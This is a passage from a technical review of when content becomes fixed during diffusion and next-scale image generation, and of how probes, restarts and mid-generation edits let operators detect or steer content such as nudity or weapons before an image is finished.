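The abrupt transition exists only if $sf<1$. When $sf>1$, the data has too little redundancy, so errors spread upwards faster than the neighbouring symbols can correct them, and in a deep tree even slight noise destroys the class. Real images are not regular trees, and no trained network has learned the exact rules of its data. Still, the model predicts that the regions that change together are largest at an intermediate noise level, which the spectral account does not. In their follow-up, Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on random patterns that had a power-law spectrum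 like that of photographs, but no hierarchy. The regions that changed together kept growing until the noise reached its maximum. The spectrum alone therefore can't account for the transition seen in images and text.

This supports the distinction between low-frequency content and high-level meaning. A large orange patch is low-frequency but means little, while the difference between a gun and a phone in someone's hand is high-level and depends on fine detail.

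### The critical-window theorem

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, prove a more general result that does not assume a tree. The result concerns the critical window, a short stretch of generation in which a particular feature of the output is settled. They sort all possible outputs into groups and pick a small set of groups $S_{\text{init}}$ inside a larger set $S_{\text{target}}$, such as brown cats inside cats. Let $p^S$ be the distribution of outputs from a set $S$, and $p_t^S$ the same distribution after noising up to time $t$.

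The theorem compares distributions by their total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if an observer could always tell which one a sample came from. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, define two times:

$$T_{\text{start}} = \text{the largest } t \text{ with } \mathrm{TV}\big(p_t^{S_{\text{target}}},\, p_t^{\text{rest}}\big) \ge 1-\epsilon^2$$

$$T_{\text{end}} = \text{the smallest } t \text{ with } \mathrm{TV}\big(p_t^{S_{\text{init}}},\, p_t^{S_{\text{target}}}\big) \le \epsilon$$

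Up to $T_{\text{start}}$, noised cats are still distinguishable from everything else. From $T_{\text{end}}$ onwards, noised brown cats look like noised cats in general. Now take brown cats, noise them to some level $T$ between $T_{\text{end}}$ and $T_{\text{start}}$, and regenerate. If $p^{S_{\text{init}},T}$ is the distribution of the results, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p^{S_{\text{init}},T},\, p^{S_{\text{target}}}\big) \le \epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

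where $W$ is the share of all outputs that lie outside $S_{\text{target}}$ divided by the share inside. In words, the results look like a random selection of cats of every colour. During generation, then, there is a period when the model has settled on a cat but not yet on its colour.

The proof bounds the distance in two steps. First, when noised brown cats are nearly indistinguishable from noised cats, putting both through the same generator can't make them easier to tell apart, so the difference between them adds at most $\epsilon$ to the distance. Second, because noised cats still look different from everything else, regeneration rarely produces anything but a cat, which accounts for the second term.

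The theorem assumes only that each noising step depends on nothing but the current state, that the noising works the same way for all groups, and that the generator reverses it exactly. Li and colleagues apply the theorem to the distribution the generator actually produces and do not address how well that distribution matches the training data. The groups can have any shape. In the earlier theorem by Li and Chen, each group had to consist of compact, single-peaked clusters, and the error bound got worse as the data gained dimensions.

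Even so, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a feature has a window, because $T_{\text{end}}$ may be larger than $T_{\text{start}}$. The term $W$ is a particular problem for safety applications. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a target set that makes up half of all outputs, the bound is a tight 0.017. If the target set is a kind of harmful content that makes up 1% of outputs, $W$ is 99 and the bound rises to 0.71. That is too loose to be very informative, so the theorem is useful for rare content only when the separation is much cleaner.

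The result also covers language models that write from left to right. For these models, "noising" a text means deleting words from the end, and regenerating means letting the model continue from what is left. Li and colleagues tested three small language models on seven sets of 400 reasoning questions. They cut each answer at various points and generated 100 continuations from each cut. In 42% of the solutions that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for a set of mathematics problems, the chance of arriving at the same final answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. The figures for the other two models were 30% and 17%. Solutions with such a jump were correct less often, with a gap of 41 percentage points for Llama on the mathematics problems.

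In one of their examples, the jump came where the model first wrote the correct formula. A monitor of a left-to-right model can read such a formula as soon as it appears, and later steps won't revise it. In an image diffusion model, no single visible mark corresponds to the jump.

Li and colleagues work out a case of masked text with just two possible outputs. One visible token is enough to tell them apart if it is at a position where the two texts differ. If a share $t$ of the tokens is masked at random, the chance that all $n$ differing positions are hidden is $t^n$. With 90% of the tokens masked, texts that differ in 20 places can be told apart 88% of the time, but texts that differ in one word only 10% of the time. If the meaning of a sentence depends on a single "not", it is equally likely to be settled at any point in the process, rather than in a narrow window.

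### Two classes, worked through

The simplest continuous case also shows how quickly a monitor's chances improve. Suppose there are two equally common classes. The images in each follow a bell curve with unit variance in every direction, centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. Noising follows

$$x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the random noise again. The image's own variance shrinks exactly as fast as the noise grows, so the noisy states of each class still have unit variance. Only their centres move, to $e^{-t}\mu$ and $-e^{-t}\mu$. The best possible monitor checks which of the two centres the noisy state is closer to. It is wrong only when the random spread along the line between the centres exceeds $e^{-t}\|\mu\|$, half the distance between them. It is therefore right with probability $\Phi(e^{-t}\|\mu\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative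 distribution function of the standard bell curve.

The turning point is $t = \ln\|\mu\|$, when the distance from each centre to the midpoint equals the spread. The last column gives the chance that an image restarted from the noisy state with fresh noise ends in the same class as before.

| Time $t$ | Best monitor is right | Restart ends in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln\|\mu\| + 2$ (noisier) | 55% | 51% |
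| $\ln\|\mu\| + 1$ | 64% | 56% |
| $\ln\|\mu\|$ | 84% | 78% |
| $\ln\|\mu\| - 1$ (cleaner) | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The monitor is right more often than the restarts agree because it always predicts the more likely class, whereas a restart samples the class again from the remaining probabilities. So 78% restart agreement doesn't limit a monitor to 78% accuracy.

Theorists call such windows narrow because the formula for their width doesn't include the number of pixels, so a larger image doesn't widen them. In practice, the window can still cover many steps. On the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the entire process lasts about five of these time units. If $\|\mu\|$ is 7.4, which puts the turning point at $t=2$, the best monitor is right 64% of the time at 23% progress, 84% at 37% and 99.7% at 56%. The window takes up a third of the generation even in this idealised case.

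### Finding the transition in trained models

The idea of such transitions in diffusion came from statistical physics. *Score Shocks* (2026) traces it to Raya and Ambrogioni, who in 2023 found a critical noise level at which generation paths split and commit to different outcomes. Physicists now call the split into classes "speciation", which *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) describes as the moment when the class structure becomes detectable against the noise.

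The most direct way to find when content is decided is to restart generation from intermediate points and see whether the outcome changes. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) paused 320 generations of small CIFAR-10 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each paused image 12 times, making 46,080 restarts. Noise levels are given as the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. Khilar treated an image as settled at a noise level if no more than one of its 12 restarts ended differently from the original run, provided that the same was true at all lower noise levels. Whether the image would show a vehicle or an animal typically settled at a noise level of 2.4, and the exact class at 1.1. Although these levels differ by about a factor of two, they correspond to about 60% and 70% progress on the sampler Khilar used. An overseer who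 recognised "vehicle" as soon as it was settled would therefore have only about a tenth of the sampling steps before the type of vehicle was settled too.

Restarting an image hundreds of times takes far more computation than generating it once, so researchers have looked for indicators that require less. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, avoid generating images. They add noise to real images of two classes and record when the statistics of the two groups become practically equal. In theory, the statistics become exactly equal only at infinite noise, so the recorded time depends partly on the chosen threshold. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) uses information theory to find the decision windows of trained models whose data distribution is unknown. Ambrogioni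 (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, studies a model trained on ImageNet and places the window where distant parts of the image vary together most strongly. For text diffusion, *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) proves that a statistic from a single query to the network can identify the window in a theoretical setting with two-valued tokens.

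Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, linked two generations in DiT-XL/2 so that each influenced the other, cut the link after a number of steps, and checked how similar the two finished images were. The broad structure became fixed well before the fine detail at every link strength they tried.

Indicators that take less compute than restarts seem to be better at finding the order of events than the timing. Khilar tested one based on the noise level at which a classifier's scores for a whole population of images split into two groups. It ranked the pairs of classes in nearly the same order as the restarts did (rank correlation 0.73–0.88), but rescaling the scores shifted the estimated noise levels by a median factor of 4.5. Zhang and colleagues examined the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, which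 any system with guidance already computes. In DiT-XL this difference peaked at about 80% progress, long after the class had settled at 50%. In Stable Diffusion 3 the peak and the settling point coincided. An overseer could use such an indicator to learn which features settle first, but would need restarts to find out when.

### Determined, readable and changeable

Restart experiments measure whether an outcome is determined. An overseer's ability to read that outcome also depends on what they can see and compute, and whether they can still change it depends on which interventions they have.

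With a random sampler, part of the outcome is still undecided because the program has not drawn the noise for the remaining steps. A monitor can at best predict the probability that a run restarted from the current state ends in a given class, which Khilar calls the committor. For a perfect model, this equals the probability of the class given the noisy state, which is what an ideal classifier of noised images would output. The class is then determined to the same degree that an ideal monitor can predict it.

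Real monitors fall short of this ideal. Khilar's ten-class classifier for noised images was right 34% of the time at a noise level of 4 and 64% at a level of 1. It reached only 85% on nearly clean images, although a stronger classifier identified finished ones with 98% accuracy. Some of the errors at higher noise must therefore also come from the classifier rather than from missing information.

With a deterministic sampler, the output is fixed from the start, so early uncertainty is only about what an observer can work out. In the two-class example, the sampler pushes the state away from the midpoint between the classes at every step, so the state never crosses to the other side. The side on which the starting noise falls therefore decides the class, and anyone who knows $\mu$ can read it with certainty at 0% progress. An ideal classifier of noised images would give nearly even odds at that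 point. Those odds would be correct for a random sampler, but they don't account for how this one behaves.

No such simple rule is available for a real generator. The reliable way to find out where the starting noise leads is to run all the remaining steps, and then reading the draft has no benefit. Running fewer, larger steps would take less computation, but would not necessarily produce the same image. Khilar found that the number of steps affected even how often a network produced each class.

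The difference between the two cases depends partly on whether the operator keeps a record of the seed, the starting number from which a computer usually produces "random" noise. An operator who fixes the seed in advance makes a random sampler deterministic and can replay any generation exactly.

Resampling tests also mean something different when the sampler is deterministic. Restarting from a saved state always gives the same result, which would suggest that everything is settled from the start. Adding noise to a finished image and regenerating it still gives varied results, but these show what happens from similar noisy states, not whether the original generation could have ended differently.

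An outcome that is fully determined can still be changed. In the resampling test, even the class of a finished image can change if enough noise is added, though most of the image must then be generated again. An operator can also steer the process during generation. Khilar used a classifier to steer each step so that all classes would appear equally often. After two rounds of adjustment, the imbalance between classes had fallen from 0.134 to 0.051, about what chance alone would produce, and image quality was unchanged.

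Intervening earlier is not always more effective. When Zhang and colleagues gave DiT-XL the label "golden retriever" only between 30% and 80% progress, it still produced a recognisable dog. The result was much worse when they supplied the label at all other times instead. When the label was present for only a tenth of the process, class errors were least frequent if that tenth fell at about 50–60% progress. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a single sample, judged by eye. Interventions between time steps 200 and 110, counting down to the finished image, altered it dramatically, while interventions between steps 400 and 250 had much less effect. An overseer who spots a problem early may therefore do better to wait before redirecting the image, or to keep intervening until the most sensitive period has passed.

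## Probing experiments: what can be read inside an unfinished image

Restarts show when an outcome is settled. But to read that outcome from an unfinished image, researchers usually train a probe on the generator's internal activations. If the probe correctly predicts a property of the finished image in cases it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain information about that property.

A successful probe doesn't show that the generator uses the information the probe reads. Activations might reveal where the horizon will be only because they carry a trace of the starting noise that no later layer uses. To demonstrate use, researchers have to alter the information and check whether the image changes too. Operators can redirect the image by editing this information only if the generator uses it. A monitor can predict the image from a correlation alone, but its predictions are then more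 likely to fail on unfamiliar prompts.

A failed probe proves little, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe. A more powerful probe finds more, but it may compute part of the answer itself. In principle, a large enough network given the noisy state could learn to finish the generation. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations. Some also train the same probe on a generator with random weights, to see what score it can reach when the generator has learned nothing.

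### Foreground and depth

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (*Beyond Surface Statistics*, 2023) used linear probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on flat images, represents scenes in three dimensions. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and discarded unsuitable ones, such as corrupted pictures and flat comic art, leaving 246 for training and 371 for testing. One existing vision program marked the most prominent object in each finished image, and another estimated the depth of every pixel. Chen and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each step.

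They scored the object masks with the Dice coefficient $D$, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. When the masks partly overlap, $D$ is higher than the overlap measure defined earlier, which equals $D/(2-D)$.

| Source of the activations | Dice at step 5 of 15 | Dice at step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder that converts latents to pixels | 0.15 | 0.71 |
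| Image generator with random weights | not given | 0.30 at best |

A third of the way through generation, the probes located the main object almost as well as they ever would. The depth probes leveled off more slowly. Their error was 0.53 at step 5 and 0.47 at the end, compared with 0.95 for random weights.

The random network is a weak baseline, but the same paper contains a stronger one. For a later experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in images 512 pixels wide. The shifted masks had the right size and shape but were in the wrong place, and their median Dice score against the originals was still 0.46. The probes scored much higher, at 0.84, so they were reading position and not just typical size.

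Chen and colleagues also ran the two vision programs on pictures decoded during generation. The object detector found nothing in the early pictures, and the depth program failed until step 11. But these pictures were decoded from the noisy state, and using the clean estimate would have been a fairer comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that an overseer needs access to activations.

### Layout at the first step

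Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layout even earlier, in the same version of Stable Diffusion. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. For the activation vector $x$ at one location in the image, the autoencoder computes

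$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest of the rest. Here $x$ had 1,280 entries and $z$ had 5,120, of which at most 10 or 20 were nonzero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.

Features that matter at the start of generation may not exist at the end, so Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They did this for three blocks of the network and for activations computed with and without the prompt. The training data came from 200,000 prompts.

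To name the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 prompts and had vision programs label and outline the objects in them. If the region where a feature was active had an overlap of more than 0.5 with an object's outline, they listed that object's name under the feature in a concept dictionary. One feature might stand for "lawn, grass, golf course".

To predict a layout, their program looks up the most active features at each location and averages the word vectors of the features' names. Word vectors are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. The program then compares each location's average with the vector of a noun from the prompt, such as "palm". The locations where the two are similar enough form the predicted mask.

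Tinaz and colleagues tested this on 5,000 new prompts. At the first step, when the network was processing pure noise and its clean estimate showed nothing recognisable, the predicted masks had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished images. That figure comes from the block with the coarsest grid, 8×8 cells for the whole image, and another block with a 16×16 grid gave more accurate masks. Scores at later steps, which the paper gives only in a plot, rise until the middle of generation and then level off, partly because the vision programs' outlines were often less accurate than the late predictions.

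This experiment used the deterministic sampler, so the outcome was already fixed. These results suggest that a single pass through the network can reveal part of the outcome without running the remaining steps.

A score of 0.26 is hard to interpret because Tinaz and colleagues report no baseline for chance or for an average layout. If an object and a randomly placed mask each cover a share $p$ of the image, their expected overlap is roughly $p/(2-p)$. That is 0.05 for an object covering a tenth of the image and 0.25 for one covering two fifths, so a score of 0.26 would be well above chance for the smaller object but close to chance for the larger one. An average-layout baseline would be stricter, since a program that always puts sky at the top and people near the middle would often be right without using the activations. Some of the features are active only in a fixed corner or along an edge,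 whatever the image shows.

Activations computed without the prompt also contained a coarse layout at the first step, although the masks were less accurate. This hints that the masks reflect more than typical positions, since those activations differ between images only because of the starting noise. But features tied to fixed positions could also produce some overlap. A more convincing test would compare each predicted mask with a second image made from the same prompt and different noise. If the overlap fell clearly, the prediction must have come from the noise of that particular generation.

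This matters for oversight because the prompt usually doesn't specify the layout. One test prompt described several men walking on dirt with palm trees in the background. It's clear from the prompt that the image will probably contain men and palms, so a probe that detects "man" adds little. But the prompt doesn't specify whether the men will be on the left or the right, or how much of the picture they will fill. A probe that predicts these details better than an average layout would must be getting the information from the draft.

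The experiment measured only where objects would be, not whether they would appear. Its program searched for nouns from the prompt, and Tinaz and colleagues left out any noun that the vision programs didn't find in the finished image. An overseer worried about a weapon that nobody asked for needs to know whether one will appear.

Sparse autoencoders also miss part of what the activations contain. With 20 active features, autoencoders trained at the first step accounted for 60–65% of the variation in the prompt-conditioned activations, and those trained at later steps for 45–57%. So an overseer can't conclude that something is absent just because no feature for it is active. The early features are also vaguer. The similarity between the names listed under a feature and their common centre averaged 0.59 at the first step and 0.66 at the last, and different features had more similar meanings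 early on.

### Which layers and steps hold which information

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, studied finer distinctions, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They added noise to real photographs and passed them through the network with an empty prompt, so no class name could leak into the activations. They then trained sparse autoencoders and small classifiers on those activations. The noise levels ran only from zero to the halfway point of the noising process, so the experiment covers the second half of generation.

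Different layers represented different properties of the image. In the middle of the network, where the grid is coarsest, features grouped photographs by the shape and position of the main subject. Two stages later, features grouped photographs by breed of cat or dog, and one stage after that, by textures such as grass. On a set of pet photographs with 37 breeds, a classifier that read the breed-sensitive stage was right 89% of the time, compared with 70% for one that read the middle. A monitor that reads the wrong layer could miss a detail that another layer represents clearly.

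The best time to read the features also depended on what was being distinguished. Breeds were clearest at a noise level of 25 out of 1,000, which generation reaches at about 97% progress if the steps are evenly spaced. Features matched a set of everyday object categories best at level 200, or about 80% progress, and much less well at 50%. This fits Khilar's restart experiments, in which the broad type of object settled before the exact class. Kim and colleagues suspect that moderate noise makes features more general, but they leave the explanation open.

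Identifying breeds earlier in generation reduced accuracy more in some models than in others. From level 25 to level 200, the best accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.9% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 88.6% to 83.0% in the diffusion transformer DiT, and from 84.1% to 76.1% in DeepFloyd IF, which works on pixels. A timetable measured on one model is therefore only a rough guide to another.

Findings differ on how well diffusion transformers preserve position. Kim and colleagues found that regions blurred together in DiT's activation maps, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5's maps separated objects clearly. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on another diffusion transformer, PixArt, and found features that marked particular places, including an eagle's beak. Other features corresponded to "near", "far" and "shadow". The two groups studied different models with different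 methods, so both findings may be right.

In *TIDE*, Huang and colleagues gave each autoencoder the step number so that it could be used at every step of the generation. The features changed most when contours formed in the image, which supports the coarse-to-fine order. But they didn't measure how accurately a property could be read at each step, so an overseer can't use their results to tell when a given property becomes readable.

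*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that all these features also share. Researchers usually name a feature after the images that activate it most strongly, but those images may have several things in common. Smiling changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so it is unclear which of the three a "smile" feature responds to. Similarly, an overseer might rely on a "knife" feature that responds to anything shiny on a kitchen table. *CASL* therefore starts from a written description of each concept and trains a small mapping to find the features that make an image fit that description better.

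### Predicting the quality of the finished image

The strongest early readings so far predict how good the finished image will be. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) wanted to save computation for people who generate several images from one prompt and keep only the best. For each of four generators, they made 500,000 images from 100,000 captions, using five different starting noises per caption. Their probe is a small neural network that reads activations from one block of the generator and, for most scores, also receives the prompt. It learns to rank unfinished images as an automatic scorer ranks the finished ones.

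The experiments used eight scorers. Among them, ImageReward approximates human preferences, BLIP-ITM measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt. The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A correlation of 1 means both sets of scores rank the images in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

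| Progress | ImageReward | BLIP-ITM | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

Guo and colleagues argue that ImageReward and BLIP-ITM depend mostly on layout, which forms early, while some other scores depend more on fine texture. If that were the main reason for the lower correlations, they should rise as texture emerges, but they hardly change between 20% and 60%. The paper's other explanation, that some scores fall in a narrow range and so are hard to rank, fits the flat correlations better.

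To compare the probe with the visible draft, Guo and colleagues also decoded the clean estimate at 20% progress and scored it with BLIP-ITM. The correlation with the final score was only about 0.52. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on unfinished states, while BLIP-ITM was trained on finished pictures. A scorer trained on clean estimates might close much of the gap, but an overseer who applies an existing classifier to early drafts should expect a large loss of accuracy.

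In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted ImageReward scores from cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each region of the image draws on each word. In one example, the map for "building blocks" was diffuse at step 5 of 25, and the finished image contained no building blocks. In another, the maps for a woman, a hat and bananas were sharply focused, and all three appeared. These examples hint that a monitor might be able to use such maps to predict whether a requested object will appear, but Cui and colleagues tested only the prediction of overall scores.

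Cui and colleagues reported lower correlations than Guo and colleagues. On FLUX.1-dev, a generator both groups tested, Cui's probe reached 0.52 at the first step, 0.76 at 20% progress and 0.79 at 40%, while Guo's reached 0.99 at 20% for the same scorer. The two probes used different signals and different amounts of training data, which may explain some of the difference.

A high correlation can also come from differences between prompts. If a generator handles "a red apple" well and "seven people juggling" badly, a probe can rank the resulting images correctly without learning anything about an individual draft. Choosing among several drafts made from the same prompt removes those differences, and the two studies' results diverge even more on this test. With FLUX.1-dev, Guo and colleagues chose one of five drafts at 20% progress and raised the average ImageReward from 0.92 to 1.79. Cui and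 colleagues chose one of ten at the same point and raised it from 1.02 to 1.06. Cui and colleagues had a larger gain on the older model SDXL, from 0.71 to 0.82.

The larger gain is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. In a separate test with 1,000 captions, Guo and colleagues reached about 1.36 by choosing one of ten FLUX drafts and only 1.45 by choosing one of a hundred. Choosing among more drafts should produce a better image than choosing among five, unless the captions differed greatly. Still, all these tests showed some improvement with the prompt held constant, so the probes must have detected something in the drafts, though the amount could be anything from slight to substantial.

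Guo and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one generator worked on the other three, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98. An operator would then not need a new probe for every model. But the probe receives the same prompt whichever model generates the image, which could account for part of the transfer. When Guo and colleagues removed the part of training that ties the probe's internal representation to the prompt, its correlation on FLUX fell from 0.99 to 0.66.

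### A timetable of readable properties

| Property | When probes could read it | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position of objects | Roughly at 0% progress, levelling off by 50% (Tinaz and colleagues) | No average-layout baseline, and only objects that did appear |
| Main object and depth | Nearly as well at 33% as at the end (Chen and colleagues) | One model and 371 test images |
| Object class | Best at about 80% (Kim and colleagues) | Noised photographs, second half of the process only |
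| Breed | Best at about 97% (Kim and colleagues) | As above |
| Style | Features present at the first, middle and last step (Tinaz and colleagues) | No measure of accuracy |
| Texture | Features found near the end (Kim and colleagues) | No comparison across steps |
| Overall quality | Mostly by 20% (Guo and colleagues, Cui and colleagues) | Unknown share due to the prompt |

The features matched object classes best at 80% progress, but classes may be readable before then. The class of a generated image can settle much earlier, as it did at about 50% in DiT-XL. The prompt often names the class anyway. It may also name the style, so a feature for "painting" at the first step may just reflect a word in the prompt.

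How early an image can be read also depends on where the overseer looks. Tinaz and colleagues saw nothing recognisable in Stable Diffusion's clean estimate at the first step, while Wang and Vastola had seen a rough outline. Both teams judged example images by eye, and "recognisable" is a stricter standard than "outline". Either way, an overseer watching only the picture would have had little to act on at that step.

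## Intervention experiments: until when an image can be changed

To test whether a generator relies on the information that probes detect, researchers edit the draft's features partway through generation, let the model finish, and check whether the image changes as predicted. If strengthening a "dog" feature in the top-left corner puts a dog there, later steps use the draft as a plan. Making such edits at different points in generation also shows how late the image can still be changed.

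These experiments also have weaknesses. A large edit can damage an image so badly that the targeted object disappears along with much else, so a fair test also needs edits of the same size elsewhere. A failed edit doesn't prove that the image could no longer change, because a stronger or better-aimed edit might have worked.

### Moving objects and changing styles

Tinaz and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 through the sparse autoencoders they had used to predict layouts. Each feature $c$ has a concept vector $f_c$, the pattern that it adds to the activations when it is active. To move an object into one quadrant of the image, they looked up every feature whose dictionary entry named the object. Then they changed the activation $x_{ij}$ at each location:

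$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = \begin{cases} x_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quadrant}\\[2pt] x_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{everywhere else}\end{cases}$$

The strength $\beta_{ij}$ is proportional to the overall size of the features at that location. The style intervention adds the vector of a single feature, such as "cartoon", across the whole image.

The layout test covered ten everyday objects and all four quadrants, and used a vision program to find the centre of the object in the finished image. The style test used 1,000 prompts and three concepts: cartoon, painting, and sea and sand. Its results were scored with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and a style edit counted as successful if the image's similarity to the concept rose at all. LPIPS measures how different the edited image looks from the original, with 0 meaning identical.

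| Progress during the edit | Object in the chosen quadrant (chance: 25%) | Style edits counted as successful | Average rise in similarity to the style | LPIPS after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| 40–80% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| 80–100% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The layout edit worked well only in the first stage, where it put the object in the requested corner four times out of five. Damage from the edit can't explain that success rate. In the middle stage, the same kind of edit distorted images but rarely moved the object, and in the last stage it changed only local details.

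The style results are less clear-cut than the success rates suggest, because any rise counts as a success and a meaningless change would succeed about half the time. The average rise is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two. Early edits rearranged the whole picture without giving it the style, while late edits changed little except texture.

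The comparison between stages is not entirely fair. Tinaz and colleagues set the strength of the layout edit to 4,000 in the first stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the last, so some of the difference may come from strength. But the middle-stage edits were already strong enough to distort the image, so raising the strength might not have helped. For the early style edits, they chose the features whose names were closest in meaning to those of the features that worked in the middle stage. Early features are vaguer, so the style edits may have failed because they used the wrong features, not because style can't be set that early.

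They suspect the early layout edit had to be so large because some information bypassed it. Stable Diffusion's network has skip connections, which carry activations past the edited block. Guidance also uses a second prediction, made without the prompt, which the edit did not change.

A monitor that waits for a reliable prediction of the layout may be too late to correct it with this edit. The masks predicted at the first step, when the layout could still be changed, were rough. By the time the predictions stopped improving, the edit could no longer move much.

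An object's identity may remain changeable for longer than its position. In one example, Tinaz and colleagues strengthened the concept "book" in the top-left quadrant during the middle stage. The large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was, but a teacup in that quadrant turned into a book.

### Next-scale models as a test case

Next-scale models are a cleaner test case because their draft is an explicit small image. Infinity, a text-to-image model of this kind, makes a 1024-pixel image from thirteen maps, which are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 32, 40, 48 and 64 tokens wide. *FasterVAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the draft develops from map to map, to find steps that could be simplified. Two measures of meaning levelled off at the map 16 tokens wide (54% progress), and two measures of structure levelled off at the map 32 tokens wide (77%). The maps up to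 16 tokens wide contain only about 5% of all the tokens, so an overseer could stop an image at that point and still save most of the computation.

The structure measures, one of which is LPIPS, respond to edges and texture as well as layout, so they can keep changing after the objects are in place. This may be why meaning settles before structure here, even though layout comes early in other experiments.

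The same team then removed the prompt partway through generation. Removing it from the map 20 tokens wide onwards barely changed how well the image matched the prompt, but removing it earlier made the match much worse. On a stricter test of whether the image shows exactly what the prompt asked for, the score stayed near its maximum only if the prompt remained until 77% progress. In one example, removing it sooner spoiled an earring. The prompt can therefore still affect small details after it has stopped affecting the subject, which matters if the detail is a weapon or an offensive symbol. Removing the prompt is a mild intervention, and a method that actively pushes against some content might still change the image at later stages.

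Jiang and colleagues looked for the point at which a particular concept enters such models. Using the scores described earlier, they found that 94.7% of the signal they targeted was in the first two scales, which together have five tokens, too few for anyone to recognise a naked figure. The scores measure how strongly the prompt's words enter the computation, not what the draft shows, so they indicate where to intervene but not when a monitor could see the concept in the draft.

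Their experiment also includes the control edits needed for a fair test. Using 500 prompts, they substituted neutral wording at 5% of the positions in Infinity, choosing the positions in different ways. They then used CLIP to score how well the image matched the target concept and the rest of the scene.

| Positions edited | Match with the target concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
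| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Random edits weakened the concept slightly but harmed the background much more. The targeted edits removed far more of the concept and left the background almost unchanged. The highest-scoring positions hardly depend on the particular image. For the same concept, they overlapped by about 90% between random seeds and 84% between prompts, whereas positions for different concepts overlapped by only 4%. An operator could therefore find a concept's positions once, in advance, and reuse them.

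The edit harmed image quality more in a broader test on the larger Infinity-8B. It reduced detections of nudity from 211 to 55 across 4,703 prompts, but the FID on ordinary captions rose from 29 to 52, which is a large loss of quality. Jiang and colleagues avoided most of this loss by retraining the model at the selected positions, but retraining changes the generator before it starts an image, so it cannot be used to redirect a particular image.

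### Removing a concept at the middle scales

In a different method, *ScaleErasure*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) skip those first two scales and intervene only at scales 3 to 8 of Infinity's thirteen, from about 15% to 62% progress. They argue that the whole composition depends on a handful of tokens at the first two scales, so steering away from nudity there also changes the scene. The grid is also too coarse there to separate a body from its background. The last scales mainly refine details, so an edit there can do little to change the content.

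Infinity writes each token as a string of bits, and its network outputs scores for the two possible values of every bit. At each of the chosen scales, ScaleErasure runs the network twice more, once with words for the unwanted concept and once with a safe replacement such as "a person wearing clothes". It then selects what to change. First it finds the positions that respond more strongly to the unwanted words than to unrelated ones such as "tree" or "sky". Within those positions, it picks the bits whose scores are nearly the same under the user's prompt as under the unwanted words. For these bits only, it replaces the usual scores with

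$$\ell = \ell^{\varnothing} + \beta\,(\ell^{\text{safe}} - \ell^{\text{unwanted}})$$

where $\ell^{\varnothing}$ are the scores without any prompt and $\beta = 3$ is the guidance strength. ScaleErasure thus reads where the unwanted concept is forming and changes the tokens there.

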